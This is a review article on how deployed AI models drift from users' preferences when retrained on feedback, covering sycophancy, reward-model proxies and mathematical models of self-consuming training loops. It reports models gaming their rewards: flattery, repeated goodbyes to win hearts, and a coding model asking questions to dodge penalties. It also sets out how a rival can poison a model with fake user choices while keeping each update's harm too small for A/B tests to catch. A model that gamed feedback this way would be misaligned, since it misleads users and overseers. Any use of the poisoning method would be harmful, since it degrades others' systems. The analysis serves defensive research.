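# Gradual misalignment of deployed AI systems from their users' preferences, and the damage it does under competition

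## What gradual misalignment is and how user feedback shapes a deployed model

Companies that run AI chatbots keep updating them after release, often using records of what users liked. They intend each update to bring the model closer to what users want. Gradual misalignment occurs when the gap between what the model does and what its users want instead widens slowly over many updates.

Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, studied how a company could pay people to pose as users of a rival's model and pick its worse outputs, which the rival then trains on. They wrote that under competition, the resulting gradual misalignment can be "highly damaging while remaining difficult to trace". They made this strong claim at the end of a review of earlier work on corrupted training data and gave no evidence for it. Their theorem and simulations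 show how false choices can push a model away from its users' preferences, but the simulations don't include lost customers or attempts to find the attacker. Both the damage and the difficulty of tracing it therefore need evidence from elsewhere. Both could also arise without a rival, because ordinary training on user feedback can move a model the wrong way too.

### From a tap on the screen to a changed model

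A deployed model is one that the public is using. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. An update replaces the model with a version trained further or differently.

Suppose a job applicant asks a chatbot whether a cover letter is ready to send. The chatbot could point out that the second paragraph repeats the CV and should be cut, but it flatters the applicant by saying the letter is excellent, and the applicant taps the thumbs-up. User feedback is any signal from users that a developer records, such as that thumbs-up, a choice between two answers, or a return visit the next day.

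*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how such a tap can be used. The team worked on Meta's chatbot, where the tap was a heart-shaped "Love" reaction instead of a thumb, and users gave one to about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages. The team assembled a million logged examples, each with up to ten turns of conversation, the chatbot's answer, and a label of 1 if the user had left a heart and 0 if not. They over-sampled the examples with hearts so that these made up a tenth of the set. The applicant's tap would be one of roughly 100,000 positive examples.

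From this set they trained a reward model. A reward is a number standing for how much people like an output, and a reward model is a separate model trained on recorded choices to predict that number. Meta's estimated the probability of a heart. Where people choose between two answers A and B, developers commonly use the Bradley–Terry formula, in which r is the reward:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

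If response A's reward is one point higher than the other response's, there is a 73% chance that a person picks A. The data doesn't record whether the applicant got an interview, but the reward model can learn from it that praise tends to get a tap in conversations like this one.

Reinforcement learning then changes the chatbot itself. The chatbot writes several answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. In its older form, the judgments come from paid annotators who follow written guidelines. Han and colleagues added the users' own reactions. They gave a helpfulness reward a weight of 0.7 and a safety reward a weight of 0.3, then trained otherwise identical versions with the heart reward weighted at 0, 0.1 and 0.3. They penalised each version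 for moving far from the original model.

Feedback can also shape a model more directly, by helping to select its training data. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the training of Meta's role-playing characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team generated several answers to each of many real user prompts, scored them, and trained the next version to imitate the best. To select this data, the team kept two of the user signals it tried: predictions of whether the user would give a thumbs-up and whether they would continue the conversation within ten minutes. In curation, users themselves pick the outputs that become training data. A self-consuming loop is repeated retraining on outputs that the same model or other models produced earlier. Adversarial curation is deliberately false selection or rating, meant to pull a model away from its real users' preferences.

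Before releasing a new version, the developer runs an A/B test, giving the new version to randomly chosen users and comparing them with users of the old one. In Han and colleagues' test, each version answered at least a million prompts. The rate of hearts rose by 9.7% at the lower weight and by 28% at the higher. The starting rate was 0.1%, so the larger gain is 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages.

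If the company likes the numbers, it releases the version and begins collecting user feedback on it. The pace of this cycle varies widely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates in about a year to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. Nie and colleagues deployed eight versions between August 2024 and April 2025. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at Cursor, which makes programming tools, describes updating a coding model from user responses as often as every five hours.

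### What users want and what they record

The applicant wants an interview, but the tap recorded pleasure at hearing that the letter was excellent. A genuine preference is what users would endorse on reflection, rather than what they click, rate or return to. When training rewards the tap, one likely result is sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. After an update in April 2025 made GPT-4o sycophantic, OpenAI conceded in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

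Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, mathematically models the gap between what users want and what a system records about them. Each user in the model has a deliberate "system 2", which decides whether to engage with an item, and an impulsive "system 1", which decides for how long. An algorithm chooses each next item to maximise engagement. For some users, the items that hold their attention longest are not the ones worth most to them. One example is a therapy chatbot whose validating replies prolong the conversation but delay progress.

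A user can steer the algorithm by refusing the tempting item, but each refusal gives up whatever small value the item had. Refusing pays only for someone who looks far enough ahead. When the pull of other users' tastes is too strong to overcome easily, the condition is

$$\text{horizon} > \frac{r(b)}{r(b) - r(a)}$$

where r(a) is the value of the tempting item to the user, r(b) the value of the better one, and the horizon is roughly how many coming interactions the user takes into account. Put invented numbers on the cover letter. If honest criticism is worth 10 to the applicant and praise is worth 8, the applicant must plan more than five interactions ahead before refusing praise is worthwhile. If praise is worth 9.5, the figure is twenty. Anyone with a shorter horizon accepts the praise every time, and leaves behind the same log as a person who truly prefers it.

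Shirali found that it helps to give users a signal that takes a little effort to send, such as a button that takes a moment to press and has no benefit except that the algorithm registers it. If praise holds attention twice as long as criticism and pressing the button lowers the user's payoff by 0.5, the threshold falls from five interactions to 3.25. The algorithm in this model adapts within a session, already knows how each type of user behaves, and is not retrained. The result therefore explains how recorded behaviour can mislead a developer, but not how fast retraining on that behaviour would change a deployed model.

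Han and colleagues acknowledged that hearts are only a proxy for satisfaction. They chose hearts partly because they correlated with retention: a share of hearts ten percentage points higher on a user's first day was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. But retention is also recorded behaviour, and in Shirali's model tempting, low-value items produce long engagement. Their own results show a flaw in the proxy. Users tended to leave hearts when saying goodbye, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. Training on hearts raised the share of responses containing "bye" from 0.72% to 2.0% at the lower weight and 2.8% at the higher, where the chatbot sometimes said it turn after turn. The helpfulness score fell by 4% and 16% respectively. That score came from another reward model, trained on annotators' choices, so strictly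 the finding is that two proxies for what users want diverged.

### A noisy teacher

Even sincere feedback is hard to learn from. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied the reactions people type into real chats, such as praise, corrections and rephrased requests, in two public collections, WildChat and LMSYS. In the roughly 110 conversations they labelled by hand, praise was rare and complaints were common in later turns. Praise also didn't reliably mark a good answer. Many of the LMSYS prompts that led to praise were attempts to get a model past its safety rules, and users praised the model when it complied.

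The team then trained two small models to favour praised answers and avoid criticised ones. With feedback from LMSYS, Vicuna-7B stayed at 6.09 on a test of short questions and fell from 26.0 to 21.3 on a test of longer, harder ones. Mistral-7B rose from 3.09 to 3.88 on the short questions and barely changed on the harder ones. Some of the noise may have come from the AI model that picked out the feedback for training. When the team checked it against hand labels on full conversations, it correctly classified turns as praise, complaint or neither only 55% of the time.

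Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, dispute the pessimistic view of user feedback's value. They asked models to revise poor answers with and without seeing the user's complaint. On real complaints, a large model resolved the problem in 89% of cases with the complaint and 70% without it, while a small model did so in 53% and 26%. Yet when only the revision made with the complaint had solved the problem, an AI judge preferred that revision 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one. Earlier tests also relied on automated scoring, so they may have underestimated what feedback contributes. The figures for real complaints are uncertain because the automatic check on whether a revision had resolved the complaint agreed only weakly with a human annotator. On errors that the researchers had planted, agreement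 was good and complaints still helped.

I find nothing in this exchange that rescues the thumbs-up.

A written complaint can explain what was wrong with a response, whereas a tap on a rating button gives only one bit of information. But an AI model classified only 47.9% of real complaints as applying to everyone who asked the same question. The rest resembled a user asking for a pasta recipe and then adding that it should be vegan. Training one shared model on all such requests moves it towards what some users want and away from what others want.

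### Why a gap widens

The gap between a model and its users' preferences can widen when a careless update or a rival's adversarial curation changes the model while those preferences stay the same. It can also widen when users' preferences change, for example if applicants come to distrust praise but the chatbot keeps giving it. Or the feedback signal may never have measured what users wanted, so that every round of training on it can widen the gap.

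Jackson and colleagues describe a clear case of a faulty signal. Part of their coding model's reward depended on the edits it made, and it could not be penalised for code it didn't write. Training therefore came to favour asking a clarifying question over making a risky edit. The rate of edits fell, although programmers still wanted code, until the team noticed and changed the reward.

Most records are harder to interpret. Nie and colleagues tested a reward model trained on preferences gathered up to late September 2024. It picked the preferred answer 72.5% of the time on data from its latest training batch, but only 55.8% to 57.5% of the time on three later batches, where guessing would score 50%. The drop may reflect changing tastes, but the chatbot and the conversations had also changed, and the people choosing were trained annotators following nearly constant guidelines.

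Gradual misalignment is distinct from changes within a single conversation. *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) describes how a chatbot and its user can go astray together over a long exchange, and cites a simulation in which even a perfectly rational user ends up believing something false. The model is not updated during such an exchange, so the exchange matters for gradual misalignment only through the feedback it leaves behind or a lasting change in what the user wants.

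### Slow change and sudden failure

A sudden failure is a large change in behaviour that appears all at once, usually with a single update or setting. The GPT-4o update, which OpenAI began to withdraw within four days, is a familiar example. Gradual misalignment supposedly differs in the size of each step, how long it lasts, how visible it is and how easily anyone can trace it, but each of these differences needs to be checked against the evidence.

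A deployed model's behavior can change gradually or in jumps, and Nie and colleagues' chatbot did both. The share of its responses with positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60% over 15 versions, or about one point per update on average. Its emoji use jumped at versions 11 and 12, then fell after the team adjusted its data. Neither change is misalignment unless users disliked the result.

How long these changes last is just as uncertain. Nie and colleagues report that unwanted changes smoothed out within a few versions, or a few months at their pace, as long as they kept monitoring. A shift that no one was measuring could last much longer.

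The claim that gradual misalignment is hard to notice rests mostly on reasoning. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) asserts that slow drift in AI agents with long-term memory "produces no detectable anomaly at any single time step". Something similar could happen across updates. If each version is one point worse than the last, and the A/B test can only detect differences of two points, ten versions in a row may pass while the model loses ten points. Comparing each version with a frozen reference, a version kept unchanged, would reveal the total loss. The comparison would also need a steady measuring instrument to separate real drift from noise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) is largely about how much apparent drift is only noise.

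Tracing misalignment can mean finding the update that introduced it, its cause or whoever is responsible. After a sudden failure, the developer at least knows which update to withdraw, but the cause may still be unclear. OpenAI, for example, combines many separately tested adjustments in one update, and it suspected that several adjustments had caused the harm together, though each had looked beneficial alone. After a slow shift, there may be no single update responsible. In Wei and Zhang's scenario, the developer would also have to connect the shift to false users, and those users to the rival who hired them. It is unknown whether this would be easier after a sudden failure.

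## Mathematical models of one AI model retrained on what users choose

Suppose a developer repeatedly retrains an AI model only on what its users choose. The mathematics of this loop is short enough to follow by hand. It can show how the model behaves in the long run if users choose sincerely, and how many insincere choices it takes to change that result.

### How a choice changes the next version

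Image generators come close to being retrained on what their users choose. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) give the example of Midjourney in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. Midjourney produces four images for each prompt, and users ask for a larger version of the one they like. Only the enlarged images enter JourneyDB, a dataset that developers can use to train later models.

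In the mathematical version, the AI model produces K outputs in each round, and a user picks one. Each output x has a reward r(x), and the chance that the user picks output k is

$$P(\text{pick } x_k) = \frac{e^{r(x_k)}}{e^{r(x_1)} + \dots + e^{r(x_K)}}$$

With two outputs, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. The developer then retrains the model until its outputs have the same mix as the picks. Write p<sub>t</sub>(x) for the share of output x in round t, and E<sub>t</sub>[e<sup>r</sup>] for the average of e<sup>r</sup> over everything the model produces in that round. When K is very large, the next round's shares are

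$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{E_t[e^{r}]}$$

Outputs that users like more than average gain share, and the rest lose it.

As an example, suppose a model has only two possible outputs, A and B, which it produces equally often at first. The value of e<sup>r</sup> is 2 for A and 1 for B, so a user who sees one of each picks A two times in three. The average of e<sup>r</sup> is 1.5, so A's share rises from 50% to 50% × 2/1.5, or 67%, in the first round, then to 80% and 89% in the next two. The odds of A against B double each round, and after ten rounds B makes up about one output in a thousand. With four candidates, as on Midjourney, A's share rises slightly less in the first round, to 63%.

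### Where sincere choices lead

Ferbach and colleagues proved the general result. If all users choose by the same reward r, the average of e<sup>r</sup> rises in each round by at least

$$\frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}_t[e^{r}]}{e^{r_{\max}}}$$

where Var is the variance of e<sup>r</sup> across the model's outputs and r<sub>max</sub> is the highest reward. Progress is guaranteed as long as users like some outputs more than others. In the long run the model produces only the outputs with the highest reward among those it could produce at the start.

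Retraining a model on the outputs users choose also makes its outputs less varied. Ferbach and colleagues tested this loop on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as airplanes, cats and ships. An image classifier, a program that assigns each picture to a class, stood in for the users. When its choices favoured airplanes, the generator was producing almost nothing else within ten rounds of retraining.

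They then rewarded any image that the classifier was confident about, whatever its class. Even without an attacker, the mix of classes still grew more and more uneven, because the classifier is more confident about some classes than others.

r represents whatever determines which reply users pick, and that need not be a genuine preference. If A is a flattering reply about a cover letter and B is an honest one, the same arithmetic raises the share of flattering replies from 50% to 89% in three rounds, even if every user chooses sincerely.

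The loop is closely related to reinforcement learning from human feedback. Ferbach and colleagues showed that, with many candidates, t rounds of picking and retraining give the same result as reinforcement learning with a weight of 1/t on the penalty for moving away from the original model. Ten rounds are therefore equivalent to training once with a tenth of the penalty. A developer who repeatedly applies a cautious update to the latest version may end up with a model far from the original.

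### Adding malicious users

Wei and Zhang added a share φ of malicious users, who choose by a false reward r̃ instead of r. With many candidates, their Lemma 3.1 gives the new update:

$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\left[(1-\varphi)\frac{e^{r(x)}}{E_t[e^{r}]} + \varphi\,\frac{e^{\tilde r(x)}}{E_t[e^{\tilde r}]}\right]$$

If the malicious users in the two-output example have the reverse tastes, so that e<sup>r̃</sup> is 1 for A and 2 for B, A's share changes as follows.

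| Malicious share φ | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 10 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 67% | 80% | 89% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 20% | 50% | 60% | 69% | 76% | 96% | 100% |
| 40% | 50% | 53% | 56% | 59% | 70% | 80% |
| 60% | 50% | 47% | 44% | 41% | 30% | 20% |

To see where the long-run figures come from, suppose B has almost disappeared. Honest choices halve its share each round, and malicious ones double it. Together they multiply its share by (1 − φ)/2 + 2φ, which is below 1 when φ is below 1/3, so B then dies out despite the attack. Likewise, A dies out when φ is above 2/3. Between these two thresholds, A's share settles at 2 − 3φ, which is 80% when φ is 0.4.

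Wei and Zhang's main result, Lemma 3.3, concerns how the true and false rewards vary together. It is easiest to understand with many candidates. Multiplying Lemma 3.1 by e<sup>r</sup> and averaging gives the exact change in how much honest users like the model's outputs:

$$E_{t+1}[e^{r}] - E_t[e^{r}] = (1-\varphi)\frac{\mathrm{Var}_t[e^{r}]}{E_t[e^{r}]} + \varphi\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_t[e^{r}, e^{\tilde r}]}{E_t[e^{\tilde r}]}$$

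The first term is the honest users' contribution, which is never negative. The second is the malicious users' contribution, which has the same sign as the covariance between the two rewards. If the covariance is positive, the rewards tend to rise and fall together, so even the malicious users' choices help. Improvement is then guaranteed, but it is not guaranteed if the covariance is negative. Lemma 3.3 extends this to any number of candidates by giving lower and upper bounds on the change, each with a variance term and a covariance term.

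Users can still gain when the guarantee no longer holds. In the first round with φ at 0.4, the honest pull is +0.100 and the malicious pull is −0.067, so the average rises by 0.033. The bounds in Lemma 3.3 put the change between −0.025 and +0.100, which allows either a gain or a loss. Negative correlation does damage only when enough people act on it. In this example, the lower bound is positive whenever φ is below 1/3, so the lemma guarantees improvement there even though the tastes are exactly opposed.

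The guarantee for positive correlation can fail when users see few candidates. For example, three equally common outputs could have e<sup>r</sup> of 2.1, 1 and 2, and e<sup>r̃</sup> of 0.1, 1 and 10. The covariance is positive, but if malicious users choose between two outputs at a time, their choices lower the average of e<sup>r</sup> from 1.70 to 1.68. The loss is small, and honest users outweigh it unless about 80% of users are malicious. The proof in Wei and Zhang's appendix fails in such cases because it divides by a single extreme value of e<sup>r̃</sup>, although different pairs of outputs need different divisors.

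The correlation also depends on the model's current outputs, so it can change as the model does. Malicious users might agree with honest users that garbled cover letters are bad, but prefer a mediocre letter to an excellent one. Their choices then help honest users while garbled letters are common, but work against them once those letters are gone.

### Why sabotage can look like slow progress

A developer who sees A rise from 50% to 53%, 56% and 59% has no obvious reason for alarm. Honest choices would have raised A to 89% by then, but the developer has no record of that to compare against. Strictly, this isn't gradual misalignment, because the gap between the model and its users is shrinking. The attack slows A's rise and stops it at 80%.

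If the model is already good, with A starting at 95% and φ still at 0.4, A's share falls towards the same 80%. It loses about a third of a percentage point in the first round and never more than half a point in any round, and it is down to 91% after ten rounds. Drops that small could get through an A/B test every time. In this loop, the same attackers who limit how much a new product improves would also slowly make a mature one worse.

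The number of malicious users this takes depends on how strong people's preferences are. If honest users prefer A to B by c to 1, and malicious users prefer B by the same ratio, B survives once the malicious share φ exceeds 1/(1 + c), which is a third when c is 2 but only a tenth when c is 9. Real malicious users also have no reason to limit themselves to the mild preferences of the honest users in the example. If they always pick B, a malicious share of 10% is enough to hold A at 80%.

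In practice φ is a share of recorded choices, which may be very different from a share of users. If hired accounts on Meta's chatbot gave a heart to every message they received and everyone else gave one to the usual 0.1%, the hired accounts could leave 40% of the hearts while receiving fewer than 0.1% of the messages. Limiting each account's weight would reduce this effect but also discard information from the most active honest users.

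The formula is the same for a saboteur and a sincere user with unusual tastes. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, studied the same update with two legitimate groups in place of honest and malicious users. They count the survival of both groups' favourites as a success, because the minority keeps something it likes. They also trained an image generator on CIFAR-10, with each group favouring one class. When the minority's taste determined 10%, 20% or 30% of the choices, the generator collapsed almost entirely onto the majority's class. At 40% and 50%, it kept a mix. The turning point is close to the one-third in the two-output example, but this may be a coincidence, because the turning point depends on how strong the tastes are.

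Wei and Zhang object to filtering out suspicious feedback because a developer who discards unusual choices to protect the model would also silence minorities.

### The image experiments

Wei and Zhang tested their attack on image generators. The attacker aimed to make a rival's generator produce the images its users like least, while keeping the false choices close enough to real ones to avoid suspicion. The attacker could reverse at most 20% of the preference pairs, each of which records which of two images a user prefers.

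The researchers simulated the users. For CIFAR-10, they numbered the classes from 0 to 9 and set the reward at 10 minus the class number, so the simulated users liked airplanes most (10) and trucks least (1). A classifier with 92.8% accuracy assigned each generated image to a class. In each round, the generator made 50,000 images, and a reward model trained on the preference pairs selected 25,000 of them for retraining.

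After one round, the average reward was 6.36 without an attack and between 5.47 and 5.65 under the five attack methods. A generator that made all ten classes equally often would score 5.5, so the attacks had roughly cancelled the first round's progress. At this stage a developer would have seen a disappointing update, much as in the two-output example.

Over further rounds, honest selection produced more and more airplanes. Under the attack that the researchers followed for longest, the average reward kept falling, and the output became mostly horses and ships, two of the least-liked classes. The pictures stayed recognisable, so a check on image quality alone could have missed the change. The average reward also fell steadily under attack on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. In that experiment, the imaginary users preferred classes that came earlier in an alphabetical list,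 and the classifier was right only 72.6% of the time.

Wei and Zhang's table doesn't support their claim that their simpler, heuristic methods were weaker than their gradient-based ones, which calculate how each reversal would affect the result. A lower reward means a more effective attack, and the gradient-based methods reached 5.60 and 5.65. The two simplest heuristics reached 5.56 and 5.60, and one that needs more computation reached 5.47, the lowest of any method. The table gives only one figure for each method, so differences this small may be noise.

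Randomly chosen reversals had no consistent effect. In one run the average reward rose slightly and then fluctuated, in another it eventually rose, and in a third it declined gradually throughout. The third run matters for accidental misalignment because it resembles a slow attack, even though nobody chose the reversals to lower the reward. But 80% of the pairs were still correct, so some of the variation may come from the training itself. Three runs are too few to tell how often careless feedback would cause such a decline.

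These experiments differ from the theory with φ at 20% in who makes the picks. In the theory, malicious users make some of the picks and honest users make the rest, so honest users always influence the generator. In the experiments, the reversed pairs went into training a reward model, and that corrupted model then made all the picks. This explains how a 20% budget could reverse the generator's direction, when a 20% share of malicious users with mirrored tastes would only have slowed it down. The experiments are closer to the practice of chatbot developers, who also train reward models on feedback, but the theory's thresholds don't apply to the experiments.

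### Real data as a defence

An obvious defence is to keep some training data that doesn't come from the loop. For an image generator this could be a fixed set of photographs. Wei and Zhang call this real data, and write its share of the training as 1/(1 + λ), so that a large λ means little real data. Their Lemma 3.4 starts the model from the real data and gives a long-run lower bound:

$$E_t[e^{r}] \ge E_{\text{data}}[e^{r}] + \varphi(1+\lambda)\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\min}$$

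Here Cov<sub>min</sub> is the lowest covariance between the true and false rewards in any round. If it is positive, honest users end up liking the model's outputs more than the real data. If it is negative, the guaranteed level is below that of the real data, and having less real data in the mix lowers it further.

Only the direction of this bound is reliable. Adding the same constant to every false reward changes the covariance without changing anyone's choices, so the printed formula can give almost any size of effect for the same attack.

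In the two-output example, if half of each round's training data is real, with A and B equally common in it, and all users are honest, A's share settles at 64% instead of 100%. With φ at 0.4 it settles at 53% instead of 80%, so the real data makes the result worse. With φ at 0.8 it settles at 41% instead of 0%. In every case the real data pulls the model towards an even split, which is a defence only if the attack would otherwise have led to a worse mix than that.

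Wei and Zhang's experiments fit this account. They mixed CIFAR-10 photographs with the attacked images in several proportions, and the generator's output moved back towards the photographs' even mix of classes, but not towards the airplanes that users wanted. They concluded that a limited amount of real data "fails to defend against adversarially curated data". *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, summarises the role of real data in that work as "Improves robustness". Both descriptions are fair, because an even mix is better for the imaginary users than horses and ships, but much worse than what honest choices would have given them.

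Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, studied users who are sincere but noisy and differ from one another. Without any real data from outside the loop, a tiny change in the rewards can completely change the final result. If A and B are almost tied, for example, a slight shift in taste decides whether the model ends up producing only A or only B. They proved that the loop is stable when the outside share of the training data exceeds 1 − 1/K, where K is the number of outputs users choose from. This threshold is half for two outputs and three quarters for four.

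Ferbach and colleagues' guarantee that the model stays near the real data requires the same share. Smaller shares may also work, since neither result rules them out. But a developer who met the condition would give up much of the improvement that users' choices could bring.

### What the mathematics assumes

All these results assume perfect retraining, in which each new version reproduces the mix of chosen outputs exactly. Wei and Zhang acknowledge that training in practice can fall short of this. An imperfect update might lose part of both an attack's effect and the honest signal, or it might add new errors that build up over the rounds, and the theory doesn't determine which would happen.

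The choice rule is also a simplification. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2025) builds on it but cites several criticisms, including that it cannot represent circular preferences. If users prefer a short answer to a detailed one, a detailed one to a funny one, and a funny one to a short one, no set of rewards fits their choices. The rule also does not cover the many users who give no rating.

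Wei and Zhang's attacker also knows what proportion of its false choices will reach the rival's training data, and its own customers have the same tastes as the rival's. A real attacker might lack these advantages. The experiments use class numbers to represent tastes, so they can't show whether a few hired users could steer something as complicated as what people want from a chatbot. They do show that a generator can follow a corrupted reward for many rounds while still producing recognisable pictures.

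In the basic loop, only users' picks guide retraining, which is probably its biggest difference from commercial practice. Meta's team, for example, combined heart reactions with other rewards and penalised large departures from the original model. Such measures work somewhat like real data, so a deployed chatbot should move less than the two-output example suggests, whether towards good or bad outcomes.

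The loop also contains only one AI model, and its users' preferences never change. Wei and colleagues let users' preferences follow what the model shows them, and in *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) several models train on one another's outputs.

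## Mathematical models of rival AI models and users whose tastes change

Developers often train one language model on another's answers, and web data now contains the outputs of many models. A company's model can therefore pick up its rivals' tendencies without anyone attacking it. Users' tastes may also change, since people who read a chatbot's letters every day may come to like that kind of letter. Both possibilities weaken the result for a single model, in which sincere choices steadily bring it closer to what users want. They also affect whether competition can correct a misaligned model.

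### Two models that learn from each other

In *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, Zhang, Wei and Zhang study two models with separate groups of users. Each model retrains every round on a mix of real data and outputs that users picked, some of them from the other model. A model's alignment is the average reward its own users would give its outputs on a fixed set of test inputs. If both mixes contain enough real data, the models settle at a stable point where further retraining changes neither.

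Suppose one developer now adds more user-picked data. Self-influence is the effect on the alignment of that developer's own model, and cross-influence is the effect on the other model's alignment. To calculate self-influence, let λ be the user-picked share of the training data. Let h be the direction in which the picked data alone would move the model's weights, and g the direction that would raise its alignment fastest. The matrix S describes how the coupled pair settles after a small push. Then

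$$\text{self-influence} = \frac{g \cdot S h}{1-\lambda}$$

More curation makes the model worse whenever g · Sh is negative. This can happen because the curated data pushes the model in the wrong direction from the start, for example if much of it came from the other model and reflects other people's tastes. It can also happen when the data pushes in the right direction (g · h is positive) but the other model's reaction reverses the effect.

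An example with invented numbers illustrates such a reversal. Suppose the users of one writing assistant care only about accuracy. The accurate letters they pick also tend to be short, so their choices push accuracy up by 1 and length down by 2. A second assistant trains on these letters and fills the gaps with guesses, which lowers accuracy by 0.8 points for each unit of missing length. After the first assistant trains on the second one's letters, its net change in accuracy is 1 − (0.8 × 2) = −0.6, so it has become less accurate even though every user chose sincerely.

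The researchers prove that more curation is guaranteed to help if g and h point in nearly the same direction. The cosine of the angle between them must exceed 1/√(1 + k²), where k shrinks as the coupling distorts directions more. In their worked example, this guarantee requires an angle below about five degrees, but the angle is 45 degrees, and more curation lowers alignment at the stable point. However, calculating the example round by round shows that the models swing further away from that point and never reach it. The cover-letter loop does settle, so reversals don't depend on this flaw. A larger simulation in the same paper also settled, and with strong coupling, more curation of one model improved that model but made the other worse.

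The team also ran the loop with two image generators trained on CIFAR-10. One generator's simulated users liked warm colours and the other's liked cool ones. Each generator trained on 8,000 images per round, half of them real photographs and half user-picked. The team then gave the warm generator 2,000 extra picked images per round, which raised the picked share of its training images from 50% to 60%. The effect of these extra images depended on how many picked images each generator took from the other.

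| Warm generator's picked images that came from the cool one | Cool generator's picked images that came from the warm one | Effect on the warm generator | Effect on the cool generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | Alignment rose | Alignment fell |
| 20% | 30% | Alignment rose | Cool tones faded |
| Over 30% | Under 40% | Alignment fell | Alignment rose |
| 70% | 80% | Little change | Little change |

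In the third row, extra curation backfired on the model that received it. The researchers attribute this to the simpler of the two mechanisms: many of the extra images came from the cool generator and pushed the warm one the wrong way. A developer could make the same mistake by counting all picked data as feedback from its own users. The experiment can't show how often that happens, because the tastes were directly opposed and some generators ended up producing almost single-coloured images. The paper describes these set-ups as stress tests.

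A test with small language models showed that a developer could also miss the influence of another model. One model summarised long articles and the other paraphrased short texts, and each trained only on data from the other. Each model's score on its own task hardly changed, but its score on the other task's inputs improved. A developer who tested only the usual task would miss this improvement, and could miss a harmful change in the same way.

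Cross-influence might also hurt a company that sabotages a rival's model. If the company later trains on web data containing that model's outputs, its own model could pick up some of the damage. None of these experiments included an attacker, so this possibility is untested.

### Users whose tastes follow the model

Wei and colleagues return to a single model but let its users change. They describe each output x by a list of features f(x), such as how flattering or honest a letter is, and describe users' tastes in round t by a matching list of weights w<sub>t</sub>. The reward for an output is w<sub>t</sub> · f(x). When users choose among many candidates, the two updates are

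$$p_{t+1}(x) = (1-\eta)\,p_{\text{ref}}(x) + \eta\,p_t(x)\,\frac{e^{\tau\, w_t\cdot f(x)}}{E_t[e^{\tau\, w_t\cdot f}]}$$

$$w_{t+1} = (1-\beta)\,w_t + \beta\,\bar f_{t+1}$$

The first equation describes the familiar retraining loop. A share η of the training data is picked by users, and the rest is real data, which Wei and colleagues call reference data. The number τ measures how sharply users choose. In the second equation, users' tastes move a fraction β of the way towards the average features of the model's current output.

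Suppose 90% of an assistant's letters are flattering and the rest are honest. Users mildly prefer honesty, giving it a weight of 0.6 against 0.4 for flattery. Users pick all the training data, τ is 1, and tastes move a fifth of the way each round.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 5 | Round 10 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering letters if tastes stay fixed | 90% | 88% | 86% | 83% | 77% | 55% | 0% |
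| Flattering letters if tastes move | 90% | 88% | 88% | 89% | 94% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Weight on flattery if tastes move | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

Honest AI models slowly win out over flattering ones when users' tastes are fixed. But if tastes change, users get used to flattery before their choices can eliminate it. They prefer it by the second round, and their sincere choices reinforce it from then on.

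Wei and colleagues prove that any output with distinct features can win in this way. If the model's outputs and the users' tastes both start close enough to one option, that option takes over completely and tastes come to match it exactly. The users in the cover-letter example start further away than the theorem allows, so lock-in can also happen in cases the theorem doesn't cover.

Their main experiment provides limited evidence about changing tastes. The simulated users began with a taste only for airplanes, and airplanes rose from about 10% to over 95% of the generated images in 20 rounds. When users began with a taste for cats, the generator's output shifted towards cats. But users' tastes moved only 1% of the way towards the model's output each round, so they hardly changed. The result mostly repeats what Ferbach and colleagues found with fixed tastes.

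Reference data can remove the dependence on the starting point. The pair of equations has a single stable outcome, which it reaches from any start, if

$$\eta\left(2e^{2\tau}(2+e^{2\tau}) + 4\tau e^{4\tau}\right) < 1$$

This condition is sufficient but far stricter than necessary. With τ set to 5, as in the experiments, it permits about one user-picked example in ten billion. Yet in those experiments the generator's output stayed close to an even mix of classes when 10% of its data was user-picked, whether users initially preferred airplanes or cats.

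In the cover-letter example, if half of the training data is reference data with equal numbers of flattering and honest letters, the assistant ends up writing equal numbers of each. Users lose their original preference for honesty and become indifferent between the two. Whoever chooses the reference data therefore influences what users will like.

Wei and colleagues use this influence to protect rare outputs. They wanted frogs, horses, ships and trucks each to make up at least 8% of a generator's images. When reference data spread evenly over all ten classes made up half of the training set, each of the four made up only 5.9% to 7.7% of the images. A reference set designed to meet the target kept all four above 8% while making up only a third of the training data. The method can find a way to reach a target with less reference data, but someone still has to decide which tastes deserve protection.

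### Whether a model that changed its users is still misaligned

At lock-in, the assistant writes only flattering letters and its users want nothing else. Comparing the assistant's output with users' current choices would therefore show no gap, even though the output is far from what they originally wanted.

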